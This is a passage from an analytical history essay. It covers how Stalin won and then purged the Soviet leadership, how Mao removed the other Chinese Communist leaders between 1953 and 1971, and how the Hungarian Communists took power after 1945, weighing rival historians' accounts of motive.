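On average, nine and a half years passed between a man's removal from the Politburo and his death.

### Appointments and votes

Stalin became general secretary in April 1922. The *Pravda* notice reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* names him, Molotov and Kuibyshev as the three members of the Secretariat, the party's central office. The job had been modest. Earlier secretaries filed documents, sent out circulars and carried out the leadership's decisions, according to Souvarine, an early French communist and later a biographer of Stalin. The secretaries also changed often, and Archontology's *USSR* lists four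 different line-ups in the three years before Stalin's appointment.

The Secretariat assigned party officials to posts across the country. In the usual account, this gave Stalin votes because provincial secretaries who owed their posts to the Secretariat had a large say in which delegates their provinces sent to the party congress, and through them in who sat on the Central Committee and the Politburo. The Central Committee also grew from 27 full members in 1922 to 71 in 1927, which made room for many provincial officials and diluted the older leaders' votes.

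In *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, Harris (2017) doubts that Stalin packed the party with personal followers, having found very little archival evidence that he chose people for their loyalty to him. The party had grown from about 20,000 members in early 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s, and the Secretariat could barely keep up. According to its own records, it mostly assigned officials "completely blindly".

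In Harris's account, provincial secretaries sided with Stalin because they wanted the same things he did. In 1923 Trotsky demanded that members elect all party committees and that the centre stop assigning officials. Infighting had already paralysed many local organisations, and few of their members had much education, so the secretaries expected elections to make matters worse. Elections would also have threatened the secretaries' jobs.

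Either way, the votes went to Stalin, since officials did not have to be his friends to defend the system that had appointed them. Harris's finding is also consistent with some favouritism, because the Secretariat could have assigned thousands of junior officials without scrutiny while choosing carefully for the few dozen posts that controlled large delegations.

### Three rounds of alliances

Stalin's first allies were Zinoviev, who ran the party in Petrograd (soon renamed Leningrad), and Kamenev, who ran it in Moscow. The three joined forces against Trotsky, the head of the Red Army and the best-known Bolshevik after Lenin. Stalin looked much less dangerous. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* describes him as almost unknown to the Soviet public in the early 1920s and little known even to ordinary party members.

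Trotsky made his opponents' task easier. He was ill for much of 1923 and often missed Politburo meetings, and while at home he drew up plans for industry that clashed with his colleagues' policies. They went to his flat to negotiate, and in early December they believed they had agreed on a text. Within days he began publishing articles in *Pravda* that attacked how they ran the party. In January 1924 a party conference condemned him and his supporters, and a year later he lost control of the army.

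Zinoviev and Kamenev also helped Stalin when he was most vulnerable. A document known as Lenin's testament called for Stalin's removal as general secretary because he was too rude. In May 1924 they argued for keeping him, and he stayed. Hiroaki Kuromiya notes in his chapter on Stalin in Larres (2022), *Dictators and Autocrats*, that the document may be a forgery, although Stalin never disputed it in public.

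By 1925 Zinoviev and Kamenev had turned against Stalin, who now relied on Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky. Kamenev told the party congress that December that Stalin could not unite the party's leaders. The congress backed the majority by 559 votes to 65, and almost all the opposing votes came from Zinoviev's Leningrad delegation. Within weeks Molotov led a team to Leningrad to replace Zinoviev's supporters, and Sergei Kirov took over the city's party organization.

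Zinoviev and Kamenev joined Trotsky only in the spring of 1926, in what became known as the United Opposition. By then, each of the three had lost the organisation that would have made him a valuable ally. They lost their places on the Politburo that year, and the party expelled them at the end of 1927. According to Harris, provincial officials raised few objections because they were tired of disputes that interrupted their work.

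The last round began in 1928, when the state could not buy enough grain and Stalin started to seize it from the peasants. Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky objected. They seemed well placed to resist, since Bukharin edited *Pravda*, Rykov headed the government and Tomsky led the trade unions. Stalin's side replaced their supporters in the Moscow party, then undermined Tomsky by putting Kaganovich on the trade union council. The Central Committee condemned all three men in 1929. Bukharin left the Politburo that November, and Molotov replaced Rykov as head of government in December 1930.

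Far-sighted players in the game of expulsion would not have helped with the first of these rounds. Zinoviev and Kamenev misjudged who was the greater threat. Bukharin saw the danger, and in July 1928 he secretly told Kamenev that Stalin would destroy them all, but by then Stalin had gained too much power. Each victory gave him posts to fill, and his next opponents faced a Central Committee with more members who had sided with him in the previous fight.

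### How the ban on factions worked

In March 1921 a party congress banned factions, meaning groups with their own programme and discipline. A secret clause allowed the Central Committee to demote or expel its own members by a two-thirds vote. The leaders Stalin later defeated had supported the ban when it helped them against critics such as the Workers' Opposition, which wanted elected workers' councils to run the economy.

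In practice, the party's ban on factions harmed only those in the minority. From 1924, the six full members of the Politburo other than Trotsky, along with Kuibyshev, met privately to settle business before the full meetings with him. They were themselves a faction, but they had the votes to decide who had broken the ban. When Bukharin's talk with Kamenev became known, Stalin's side used it as proof of factional activity.

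The ban therefore made it dangerous for a leader's opponents to find out how many they were. If they met to agree on a position, they gave the majority grounds to expel them, but if they did not, each had to speak up at the Central Committee without knowing who would follow. This is the coordination problem in Boix and Svolik's model, except that the allies had written the obstacle into their own rules. Many of them also believed in those rules, and Trotsky told the congress of May 1924 that nobody could be right against the party.

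As Egorov and Sonin's argument about executions would suggest, defeat was easier to accept because it did not yet look fatal. Zinoviev and Kamenev admitted their errors, and the party readmitted them in 1928. Trotsky fared worse, but Stalin exiled him in 1929 rather than having him shot.

### From the Kirov murder to the Moscow trials

Stalin had beaten every rival by 1930, but he did not yet seem safe. Kuromiya regards 1932 and 1933, when millions died in a famine, as probably the most dangerous years for Stalin's rule before the Second World War. A rumour spread that about 300 of the 1,200 delegates at the 1934 party congress had voted to remove him. Getty (2005) notes in *Stalin as Prime Minister* that the Politburo was meanwhile falling into disuse.

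On 1 December 1934 a gunman, Leonid Nikolaev, killed Kirov in the Leningrad party headquarters. Some historians have suspected that Stalin ordered the murder, but no document proves it. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, argue that Stalin used the murder to eliminate his last political rivals. The historian Matthew Lenoe stresses how much it frightened Stalin. Stalin could have been frightened and still exploited the murder. In January 1935 a court sent Zinoviev and Kamenev to prison for moral responsibility for the crime.

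The murder did not lead straight to the Great Terror, however. Khlevniuk (2015), in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*, notes that repression eased several times in 1934 and 1935, when the government wanted economic growth and an alliance with the Western democracies. He says the campaign to destroy former oppositionists and officials began in the second half of 1936.

Stalin carried out his purges through the NKVD, the commissariat that had absorbed the secret police in 1934. It already held files on people who had once opposed him or criticised his policies. Its officers tortured prisoners until they named accomplices, then invented "terrorist" or "espionage" organisations made up of the prisoners' friends, relatives and colleagues, so each arrest could supply the evidence for several more.

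The state held three public trials in Moscow. Zinoviev and Kamenev confessed to terrorism at the first, in August 1936, and were shot. A second group of former oppositionists stood trial in January 1937. Bukharin and Rykov followed in March 1938, together with Genrikh Yagoda, who had run the NKVD when it prepared the first trial. Nikolai Ezhov had replaced Yagoda in September 1936 and directed the worst of the killing. Both men were dead by 1940, and neither had run the secret police long enough to use it against Stalin.

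### The attack on officials and the army

The campaign soon reached people who had never opposed Stalin. Fifty-eight first secretaries led the Communist Party in the republics and main provinces. Twenty-four of them had lost their posts by July 1937, and eleven more lost theirs that month. Almost all were gone by the end of the year, and the NKVD usually arrested them and had them shot. Stalin criticized Anton Vainov, the party secretary in Yaroslavl, fairly mildly in March 1937. Vainov had lost nearly all his responsibilities by May, and the NKVD arrested him in June.

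The army was the one institution that could have removed Stalin by force. In May 1937 he transferred Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, its most prominent commander, from Moscow to a post on the Volga, where the NKVD arrested him within two weeks. On 2 June Stalin told a meeting of military leaders that the conspirators had wanted "to make a second Spain in the USSR". Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders were tried in secret on 11 June and executed that night. Three of the army's five marshals died in the purge. The transfer separated Tukhachevsky from officers who might have helped him, and the speed of the case gave other officers little time to react.

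Historians disagree about whether Stalin believed in the plot. Peter Whitewood has argued that he did. Quarterly Review's *Whitewashing the Great Terror* accuses Whitewood of defending Stalin and of ignoring two books by the Russian historian Nikolai Cherushev. Many foreign observers at the time thought that Stalin had crippled the army, and Hitler called him crazy, but a former Japanese attaché in Moscow expected competent and loyal officers to replace the dead. Stalin may have reasoned similarly, though the early disasters of the war with Germany suggest that he underestimated the damage.

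The best-known figures for the party elite come from *Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 'On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences'* (1956). In the text printed in TIME's *Khrushchev's Denunciation of Stalin*, a party commission found that the state had arrested and shot 98, or 70 per cent, of the 139 Central Committee members and candidates elected at the 1934 congress. The state had also arrested 1,108 of the congress's 1,966 delegates. Gregory and colleagues add that 848 of those delegates were executed.

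Khrushchev had good reason to put all the blame on Stalin, because he had taken part in the terror himself. Meduza's *70 years ago Khrushchev broke the USSR's silence on Stalinism* (2026) describes how he headed the Moscow city party from 1935, publicly called for more arrests, and in 1938 went to Ukraine to carry out the terror there. But he had much less reason to inflate the number of dead Central Committee members, whose names many in his audience knew.

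These victims were a tiny fraction of the total, and most of the others had never held high office. Khlevniuk reports that between October 1936 and November 1938 the police arrested 1.7 million people and the authorities sentenced 740,000 of them to death. His figures are about 8.5 per cent higher than the official ones, which implies an official count of roughly 680,000 death sentences.

### The dispute over motive

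Khlevniuk argues that Stalin planned the terror from the centre to destroy a potential "fifth column" of people who might help an enemy in wartime. The timing fits this motive. Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, and civil war broke out in Spain that July. On 29 September 1936 the Politburo decided to intervene in Spain, within days of Ezhov's appointment to the NKVD. Japan attacked China in July 1937, the month in which Stalin launched the "mass operations", campaigns with regional quotas for arrests and executions. Separate operations targeted Soviet citizens of German, Polish and other nationalities.

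Khlevniuk had made a similar case twenty years earlier in *The Objectives of the Great Terror, 1937–1938* (1995, published under the spelling Khlevnyuk). It quotes a prediction that a long war could bring counter-revolution in the Soviet Union if foreign workers stayed passive. The Conversation's *What Stalin's Great Terror can tell us about Russia today* also treats the terror as a pre-emptive attack on people who might side with an invader, but adds that the counter-revolution was fictional and that the violence badly weakened the country.

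Getty puts more weight on insecurity and conflict inside the apparatus. In his account, Stalin planned to allow contested elections under the 1936 constitution. Regional party secretaries feared they would lose, so they pressed him to let them crush their local enemies first. Getty's main evidence is a Politburo decision of 28 June 1937, which approved executions in Western Siberia before the national campaign began.

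Khlevniuk replies that the Siberian request began with the NKVD in Moscow, whose deputy head had told the local police chief in early June to pursue the matter. He also finds no evidence that Stalin intended a real contest, or that any secretary could dictate terms to him. The secretaries are unlikely to have started the terror, since 24 of the 58 had already fallen before July. The two historians also interpret differently a letter that Bukharin wrote to Stalin from prison. Getty quotes Bukharin linking the purge to a "transition to democracy", but leaves out that the same sentence also links it to the approach of war.

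The mass operations partly support Getty's emphasis on pressure from below. The original order set a limit of about 76,000 executions, but the final number was about 387,000. Gregory and colleagues calculate that the Politburo approved increases covering about 184,000 people, counting both executions and prison sentences. The NKVD approved another 301,000 on its own. Local police chiefs asked for higher limits and often exceeded them. Still, Stalin started the operations, and a single decree stopped them in November 1938.

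Gregory and colleagues offer a different kind of explanation, in which a ruler kills harmless people because he cannot tell who his enemies are. Let α be the share of enemies in the population and θ the largest share the regime can survive. The police label each person correctly with probability ρ. Among people labelled as enemies, the share who really are enemies is

s = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)).

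To bring the share of enemies down to θ, the ruler has to remove a fraction of the population equal to

m = (α − θ) / (s − θ).

If 10 per cent of people are enemies and the regime can survive with 5 per cent, a ruler with perfect information would remove about 5 per cent of the population, all of them enemies. If the police are right 90 per cent of the time, he would have to remove 11 per cent, half of them harmless. At 80 per cent accuracy, he would have to remove 19 per cent, more than two-thirds of them harmless. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), the published version, concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill people who are not his enemies.

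The model also helps explain why a ruler who had already won might start killing. In the example, if the regime could survive 12 per cent of the population being hostile, he would have no reason to remove anyone. If he expected a war in which 5 per cent could bring him down, he would have a reason to, even though nobody had become more hostile. Khlevniuk's explanation, based on fear of a fifth column, is therefore compatible with the economists' explanation, based on uncertainty. Remarks by Stalin's men fit this account. Kuromiya quotes the prosecutor Andrey Vyshinsky as saying that Soviet justice also neutralised people "who might commit crimes". Molotov said in the 1970s that Stalin had played it safe.

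However, Gregory and colleagues designed the model for ordinary citizens and explicitly set aside the purge of political rivals. It assumes that enemies can organise a revolt once there are enough of them, which Soviet peasants in 1937 could hardly do. Generals and provincial secretaries were better able to act together, and since all of them professed loyalty, Stalin could not easily tell who meant it. Fear of what this small group might do in a war seems the most convincing motive for purging them, although it does not explain why he judged the danger to be so great.

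### Who survived in the inner circle

The men closest to Stalin were safer than those just below them. Of the nine other full members of the Politburo elected in 1934, the state executed only one, Stanislav Kosior. Kirov was murdered, Kuibyshev died of natural causes and Sergo Ordzhonikidze shot himself in 1937. The other five, including Molotov, Kaganovich and Voroshilov, outlived the terror. Anastas Mikoyan, who became a full member in 1935, also survived it.

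Molotov, Kaganovich, Voroshilov and Mikoyan had all taken Stalin's side in the 1920s, but so had Kosior and most of the provincial secretaries. That alone does not explain why Stalin spared the four. They were also useful to him. Molotov headed the government, Kaganovich ran the railways, Voroshilov the army and Mikoyan trade, and Stalin would have had to train replacements if he had killed them. He also had little to gain from killing all four, because he could dismiss any of them.

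Taking part in the terror also bound Stalin's colleagues to him. Molotov, Kaganovich and Voroshilov joined him in signing lists of people to be shot. They could not have overthrown him in the name of the victims without answering for their own signatures.

The close associates who survived Stalin's purges still lacked the power to block him. He had relatives of several of them arrested, which Gregory and colleagues interpret as a test of loyalty. Molotov at first refused to vote for his wife's arrest, then gave in and wrote that he felt remorse for not preventing her "mistakes". Kaganovich said that his brother's arrest was none of his business. Their colleagues had little reason to expect protection from men who could not protect their own families.

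The killing of leaders continued after 1938. In 1949 the police arrested Nikolai Voznesensky, a full member of the Politburo, and Alexei Kuznetsov, a secretary of the Central Committee, on invented charges of corruption. Communist Crimes' *De-Stalinising the Soviet Union* records that the state shot them in October 1950 and imprisoned or exiled about 2,000 people with slight links to them. Khrushchev later claimed that Stalin had supervised the case personally and that most Politburo members did not know all the circumstances. Their ignorance was a convenient excuse for Khrushchev, who had been a member himself. But if the excuse was even partly true, the Politburo no longer had the shared information it needed to restrain Stalin.

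In October 1952 Stalin attacked Molotov and Mikoyan in front of the Central Committee and left them out of the new bureau at the top of the party, and neither could stop him. He died the following March, before it became clear whether he meant to have them killed, and both were back in the leadership within days.

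## How Mao removed the other leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, 1953 to 1971

Mao Zedong did not need purges to become leader, because he already led the Chinese Communist Party without a serious rival when it took power in 1949. Stalin, by contrast, had to outvote his colleagues before he could have them killed. Teiwes, in *Still Pursuing the Historical Mao*, argues that no colleague could have opposed Mao after 1949, because they credited him with turning a hopeless cause into a victory, and "to deny him was to deny themselves".

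At first, though, his colleagues could still argue with him. Deng Zihui, a senior official for rural policy, objected in 1955 that Mao was moving peasants into cooperatives too fast. He lost the argument but kept his career. In 1956 the premier, Zhou Enlai, persuaded Mao to accept slower economic growth. These men could not remove Mao, but they could sometimes block him. They lost that power over the next few years.

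### Gao Gang and Rao Shushi

Gao Gang ran the industrial north-east and headed the State Planning Commission. Rao Shushi headed the party's Organization Department, which handled appointments. In 1953 Mao seemed displeased with Zhou Enlai and with his own deputy in the party, Liu Shaoqi, and Gao took this as permission to displace them. According to *Gao Gang Affair*, Gao began asking senior officials for support that summer and leaked a draft list of Politburo members, which made Mao suspicious. Two of the men he approached, Chen Yun and Deng Xiaoping, reported him to Mao.

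Mao sided with Liu and Zhou. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Purges in 1950s China*, they accused Gao and Rao of factional activity at a Central Committee meeting in February 1954, and the committee passed a resolution on party unity. Gao killed himself that August with an overdose of sleeping pills. *The Gao-Rao affair* (Shiraev and Yang, 2014) describes a brief funeral and a tombstone whose only epitaph was his birth name. The party expelled both men in 1955, and Rao spent most of his remaining twenty years in custody.

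The party's official verdict treats Gao as a conspirator. Teiwes believes Mao "to some degree created" the affair because he was considering getting rid of Liu, then apparently drew back to keep the party united. Which account is right depends on what Mao told Gao in private, which is hard to establish. If Teiwes is right, an official who heard Mao complain about a colleague could not tell whether Mao wanted him to act on it, and could not safely ask others what they thought, since Gao was purged for doing so.

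Liu and Zhou kept their posts, and Deng Xiaoping and the general Lin Biao joined the Politburo in April 1955. Of these four, only Zhou was still in the leadership at the end of 1971.

### The Great Leap and Peng Dehuai

Mao's relations with his colleagues changed most in early 1958, although he dismissed no top leaders. In 1957 he had invited public criticism of the party, received far more than he wanted, and suppressed it. Teiwes thinks that Mao, who had known only success for nearly two decades, could not accept that he had miscalculated. Mao blamed the cautious economic policies of Zhou and Chen Yun, which he had approved. At party meetings that winter, members of the Politburo Standing Committee had to criticise themselves. Zhou lost the right to speak on the economy and came close to resigning, while party officials under Deng took over much of his economic work.

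Mao then launched the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to overtake British industry within about fifteen years by mobilising the whole population. It caused a famine that killed at least 30 million people, according to Covell Meyskens's chapter on Mao in Larres.

Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a letter to Mao in July 1959, during a leadership conference at Lushan. Mao had already started to correct some of the Leap's excesses, but he took the letter as a personal attack, which Teiwes considers a misreading. He circulated it and told the other leaders that if the army followed Peng, he would raise another one. This turned a disagreement about grain and steel into a choice between the two men, and the others chose Mao. Lin Biao, who had joined the Standing Committee in 1958, helped condemn Peng and replaced him as defence minister. Peng lived under surveillance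 in Beijing until late 1965, when Mao sent him to work in Sichuan province. Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, seized him there in December 1966 and took him back to Beijing, where they beat him. He died in 1974.

Peng's fall made the famine worse, because Mao abandoned his corrections and did not act decisively until autumn 1960. It also made other leaders afraid to bring him bad news, so he was losing the information he needed to correct his mistakes. When stronger evidence of starvation reached senior leaders in early 1960, Zhou called for an investigation but suggested that the reports might be exaggerated, and he apparently did not pass them on to Mao.

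### Whether Mao had lost power by 1962

As the famine eased, Mao left daily business to Liu and Deng. In early 1962 Liu criticised the Leap at a conference of 7,000 officials. China Books Review quotes Peng Zhen, the party secretary of Beijing, warning the same conference that exempting even a thousandth of Mao's mistakes from self-criticism would harm the party.

The foreword to a study of these years by Joffe notes that many scholars thought Mao had lost power to Liu and later attacked him to win it back. Teiwes disagrees and points to a meeting at the resort of Beidaihe later in 1962, where Liu changed course as soon as he knew what Mao wanted. This is strong evidence that Liu had not taken over, since he would hardly have given way so quickly if he had.

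In December 1964 Deng suggested that Mao need not attend a conference on the rural campaign then under way. *Between Destruction and Construction* says Deng had a reasonable excuse, because Mao had said he would deal only with strategic questions and had missed many earlier meetings. Mao may still have felt slighted, and he came anyway. When he began to explain that the campaign was about socialism against capitalism, Liu interrupted to say that there might be more than one contradiction.

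### Four removals before the main attack

Between November 1965 and May 1966, Mao removed four officials whose posts would have been useful to anyone resisting him. Yang Shangkun ran the Central Committee's General Office, which handled the leaders' papers and communications. Luo Ruiqing was the army's chief of staff, Peng Zhen controlled the capital, and Lu Dingyi headed the Propaganda Department.

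Mao relied on different allies to remove each rival. Lin Biao turned on his subordinate Luo, and the leadership heard the charges against Luo in Shanghai in December 1965. Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, worked with party ideologues in Shanghai against writers connected with Peng Zhen. One of these writers, Beijing's deputy mayor, had written a play about an upright official dismissed by an emperor, and Mao's supporters treated it as a defence of Peng Dehuai.

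On 18 March 1966 Luo jumped from a three-storey building and shattered his legs. According to ChinaFile's *China's Great Terror*, a review of a history of the Cultural Revolution, Liu remarked that suicide required technique and that Luo should have gone head first, while Deng compared him to a woman diver. Both men would soon be targets themselves. In May Liu chaired the Politburo meeting that confirmed the fall of all four. The four spent years in detention or disgrace, but all outlived Mao.

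MacFarquhar and Schoenhals argue in *Mao's Last Revolution* that the leaders missed an opportunity. As late as December 1965, those who had not yet taken sides might have joined together and told Mao that they could not go along with the charges against Luo Ruiqing. Teiwes considers collective resistance "never remotely possible". Nobody tried it, so neither claim can be tested directly. The leaders had good reason to hesitate, because Mao hid his intentions, the charges singled out individuals, and anyone who sounded out his colleagues risked being purged as Gao Gang had been. But they only had to refuse to condemn Luo, which makes the suggestion less far-fetched than deposing Mao.

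### Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping

Mao went outside the party organisation and encouraged students to attack the officials above them, whereas Stalin had arrested his colleagues through the secret police. In June 1966 the government suspended classes throughout the country, and Liu and Deng sent teams of officials to the campuses to restore order. Mao accused them of suppressing the students. That August the Central Committee moved Liu from second to eighth place in the leadership, and Lin Biao became the party's only vice-chairman. Mao had explicitly given the Red Guards permission to rebel, and the police did little to protect their victims.

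A secret body called the Central Case Examination Group reported directly to Mao and looked for evidence of treason in senior officials' pasts. According to ChinaFile, it had a staff of several thousand, including 789 army officers. One of its teams investigated Liu. In October 1968 the Central Committee expelled him from the party as a "renegade, traitor and scab". He died in detention a year later after his guards had left his diabetes and other illnesses untreated. Harvard Magazine's *Cultural Chaos* (2007), another review of MacFarquhar and Schoenhals, says the Cultural Revolution should not be seen as a Stalinist purge because it did not work through the midnight knock on the door. This is true of the violence in schools and factories but less true of the removal of senior leaders.

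Deng also lost all his posts, and propaganda denounced him and Liu together as the "Liu-Deng line". But Deng stayed in the party, and Mao made his own chief bodyguard, Wang Dongxing, responsible for Deng's physical safety. Teiwes notes that Liu was the only living top leader the party expelled during the Cultural Revolution.

### Rivals or policy

Historians disagree about whether Mao started the Cultural Revolution to remove rivals or to change policy. MacFarquhar and Schoenhals emphasise his belief that "revisionists" had worked their way into the party, the army and the universities, and would lead China away from socialism as he thought Soviet leaders had done in their own country. Michael Sheridan, in a *Sunday Times* review quoted by their publisher, says Mao had both aims. The journalist Yang Jisheng considers Liu the leader of a clique of bureaucrats rather than a helpless victim,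 according to *Library Journal*'s review of his book *The World Turned Upside Down*. A CIA study written during the purge concluded that the changes in the leadership around Mao mostly reflected his changing opinion of his lieutenants, and only secondarily their competition to succeed him.

Mao could have stopped after the meeting of August 1966 if he had only wanted to get rid of Liu. Disagreement over policy explains why he went so much further, but not why he treated Liu so much more harshly than Deng, since the two had run the same policies together. Teiwes finds the cruelty to Liu hard to account for and suspects an older resentment.

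Mao's worry about his succession may connect the two motives. Khrushchev had denounced Stalin within three years of Stalin's death, and in a circular of 16 May 1966 the party warned that people like Khrushchev were being groomed as successors in China. Mao was then 72, and Liu was his heir. If Mao believed his policies would survive only under the right successor, he had to remove Liu to protect them, even though Liu had never tried to take his place.

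### Lin Biao's rise and fall

Lin Biao gained from each of these purges. He took over the army after Peng Dehuai fell in 1959 and had soldiers study Mao's writings, a practice Mao later extended to the whole country. After Liu's fall, Lin became Mao's heir. The Communist Party of China's *Press Communique of the First Plenary Session of the Ninth Central Committee* (1969) calls him Mao's "close comrade-in-arms" and lists no other vice-chairman. By then the army was running much of the country, because Mao had used it to restore order after the Red Guards fought one another.

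Lin Biao's relations with Mao broke down after a Central Committee meeting at Lushan in August 1970. Lin's supporters wanted to keep Liu Shaoqi's former post of state chairman and to have the constitution call Mao a genius. Mao opposed both proposals. He purged Chen Boda, his former speechwriter, who had sided with Lin's group, and made Lin's leading generals criticise themselves. Over the next year he transferred several commanders. On 13 September 1971 Lin died with his wife and son when their plane crashed in Mongolia on its way towards the Soviet Union.

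In the official account, Lin wanted to become state chairman, then planned a coup and tried to assassinate Mao. Teiwes and Sun, in *The Tragedy of Lin Biao*, accept that he died in the crash but reject most of the rest. They describe a sick, reclusive man who tried to avoid promotion and followed Mao's wishes as far as he could work them out. They think he probably knew nothing of any plot and that, if plans for a coup existed, his son Lin Liguo, an air force officer, organised them.

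Much of the case against Lin comes from confessions. A military historian told Teiwes and Sun that the authorities compiled the published outline of the coup plan, "Project 571", from statements by Lin Liguo's associates. General Wu Faxian, an important witness, reportedly regretted his testimony and said he had invented parts of it to please his interrogators. The China Project's *Lin Biao flew too close to the sun* finds little reason to doubt that the plan was authentic, although its discovery was suspiciously convenient. But two authors it cites conclude that Lin Liguo acted without his father's direction. In their version, he told his father only after the plan had failed, and Lin, already distraught over his break with Mao, agreed to flee.

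In Five Books' *Books by Frederick Teiwes & Warren Sun*, MacFarquhar considers it very unlikely that Lin plotted, because plotting would have contradicted everything he had done in the Cultural Revolution. This argument is not conclusive, since a careful plotter would also have looked loyal. Still, the evidence fits Lin fleeing a purge better than attempting a coup. If he was fleeing a purge, his case resembles Goldring and Matthews's findings on coup plotters, who were at risk because they were able to remove a ruler, whether or not they wanted to.

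Lin had seen the danger. He wrote beside a passage in a history book that one should not lightly ride the tiger of political power, and he advised a friend who was about to fall from power to "be passive, passive and again passive". In the game of expulsion, a far-sighted member protects himself by refusing to join a winning side that will later turn on him. Lin could not refuse, because Mao could promote him without his consent and might have treated a refusal as disloyalty.

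Mao also purged four successive army chiefs of staff. Huang Kecheng fell with Peng Dehuai in 1959. His replacement, Luo Ruiqing, fell in 1965, and Luo's successor, Yang Chengwu, in 1968. Huang Yongsheng, who replaced Yang, fell with Lin Biao in 1971.

### The old leadership by the end of 1971

In 1956 the Politburo Standing Committee had six members. Lin Biao joined in 1958.

| Member | Position at the end of 1971 | Died |
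|---|---|---:|
| Mao Zedong | Party chairman | 1976 |
| Liu Shaoqi | Dead, after expulsion from the party in 1968 | 1969 |
| Zhou Enlai | Premier and Standing Committee member | 1976 |
| Zhu De | Off the Standing Committee since 1969, still in the Politburo | 1976 |
| Chen Yun | Off the Standing Committee since 1969, still in the Central Committee | 1995 |
| Deng Xiaoping | No post, living in exile in Jiangxi province | 1997 |
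| Lin Biao (from 1958) | Dead, after fleeing in September 1971 | 1971 |

Wikipedia's *9th Politburo Standing Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* shows that only Mao, Zhou and Kang Sheng, a security specialist who had joined in 1966, remained on the committee after the upheavals of 1970 and 1971. The purges had removed most of Mao's old colleagues from the top, but only Liu and Lin were dead. By contrast, all six of Stalin's colleagues from the 1924 Politburo had died by 1940.

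Most living members of the Central Committee also lost their seats. According to Wikipedia's *9th National Congress of the Chinese Communist Party*, only 53 of the 279 full and alternate members chosen in 1969 had belonged to the committee elected in 1956 and enlarged in 1958. About 120 other members of the old committee were still alive but lost their seats. Most had been purged, though a few had retired or stayed in favour without a seat. If all 120 had been purged, the share would be 69 per cent of the living members. ChinaFile reports that the Central Case Examination Group investigated at least 88 members or alternates, about half of those still living, although an investigation did not always lead to a purge. The share purged was therefore probably between half and two-thirds.

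That is close to the 70 per cent of Stalin's 1934 Central Committee who, according to Khrushchev, were arrested and shot. Most of Mao's victims survived, however, and many returned to office in the 1970s. Mao could therefore bring officials back when he needed them instead of training replacements, as Stalin had to.

### Why Zhou survived and Deng returned

Zhou kept his place partly by never again opposing Mao openly after his humiliation in 1958, and partly by keeping the government working while other institutions collapsed. Usefulness alone can't explain his survival, because Liu and Deng had been useful too. But Liu and Lin had each been Mao's chosen heir, while Teiwes notes that Zhou was never Mao's preferred successor. He may therefore have given Mao less reason to fear what he would do after Mao's death.

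Zhou took an active part in the purges. Harvard Magazine describes him as facilitating Mao more than restraining him, although he was perhaps the only person in a position to moderate Mao throughout. His caution could harm colleagues even when Mao was ready to forgive them. When Mao talked of bringing Peng Zhen back to work, Zhou reminded him that treason accusations against Peng were still unresolved, and nothing came of it. Teiwes can't tell whether Zhou had a personal motive or was being careful.

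Zhou was equally careful about Deng, who wrote to Mao in August 1972 to criticise himself and ask for work. Mao replied with unusual warmth. Zhou called a Politburo meeting, but it reached no decision and he did not press for one. Four months later he asked two other officials to suggest a post for Deng. They proposed making him a vice-premier, but Zhou dealt with another man's case before asking Mao, who agreed at once.

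Deng had long been one of Mao's favourites. He was a decade younger than Mao, had no history of rivalry with him, and energetically carried out whatever he thought Mao wanted. By 1973 Mao also had few experienced people left, since Lin was dead and Zhou had cancer. Later that year Mao ordered the Politburo to criticise Zhou, and Deng joined in. Mao was delighted when he heard, said "I knew he would speak", and wanted Deng brought over immediately.

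## Communist takeovers in Eastern Europe, 1945 to 1953

In most of Eastern Europe after the Second World War, communists narrowed the ruling group in two stages because they first had to share government with other parties. By 1948 they had driven out or absorbed their coalition partners, and from 1949 they purged leading members of their own parties. Stalin and Mao, by contrast, each purged a party that already ruled alone. The Eastern European communists also had a foreign patron in both stages, whereas no outsider intervenes in the game of expulsion.

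Kramer argues in *Stalin, Soviet Policy, and the Consolidation of a Communist Bloc* that only the Albanian and Yugoslav communists, and perhaps eventually the Czechoslovak ones, could have gained power without Soviet military backing. At first Stalin wanted friendly states along his western border but did not insist on communist regimes. Coalition governments could provide friendly states without an early quarrel with the United States and Britain. In late 1946 and early 1947 he began urging the communists to stop cooperating with other parties and act more boldly. By then he feared Western influence on Soviet society and wanted neighbouring governments to help him against nationalist guerrillas in the territories he had annexed.

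### Hungary, 1945 to 1948

Hungary held a free election in November 1945. The Smallholders' Party, which drew its support from peasants and much of the middle class, won 57 per cent of the vote and 245 of the 409 elected seats. The Communists won 17 per cent and 70 seats. If each party's weight in the expulsion game had been its share of the vote, the Smallholders' majority would have allowed them to expel all the other parties.

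The Soviet occupiers of Hungary insisted on a coalition, and the Hungarian Communists demanded the interior ministry, which controlled the police. Their general secretary, Mátyás Rákosi, became a deputy prime minister. Rákosi recalled in *How we took over Hungary* (1952) that his party was prepared to share other posts with its coalition partners, but never the State Security Authority, the political police.

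In March 1946 Hungary's Communists formed a Left Bloc with the Social Democrats, the National Peasant Party and the trade unions. More than 40,000 workers demonstrated in Budapest for its demands, and the Smallholders gave in and expelled 21 deputies whom the bloc called reactionaries. They kept a majority with their remaining 224 deputies, which may have made the concession seem acceptable.

That winter the police announced that they had uncovered a conspiracy and claimed that Béla Kovács, the Smallholders' general secretary, was involved. Parliament refused to lift his immunity, but Soviet soldiers seized him anyway on 25 February 1947 and took him to the Soviet Union. In May, while the Smallholder prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, was on holiday in Switzerland, the Communists accused him of leading the conspiracy. He resigned from abroad in exchange for his small son, who was still in Hungary.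 Three days later the president of the National Assembly fled as well.

The Communists then called an election for August 1947, while their opponents were splitting into rival parties. The Smallholders fell to 15 per cent. The Communists rose only to 22 per cent, even though forged ballot papers let some of their supporters vote more than once. The Social Democrats, who also won 15 per cent, were the last large coalition partner. The Communists set up a committee to "unmask" the Social Democratic leaders who resisted them, and in June 1948 they forced the Social Democrats to merge with them on Communist terms.

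### Salami tactics

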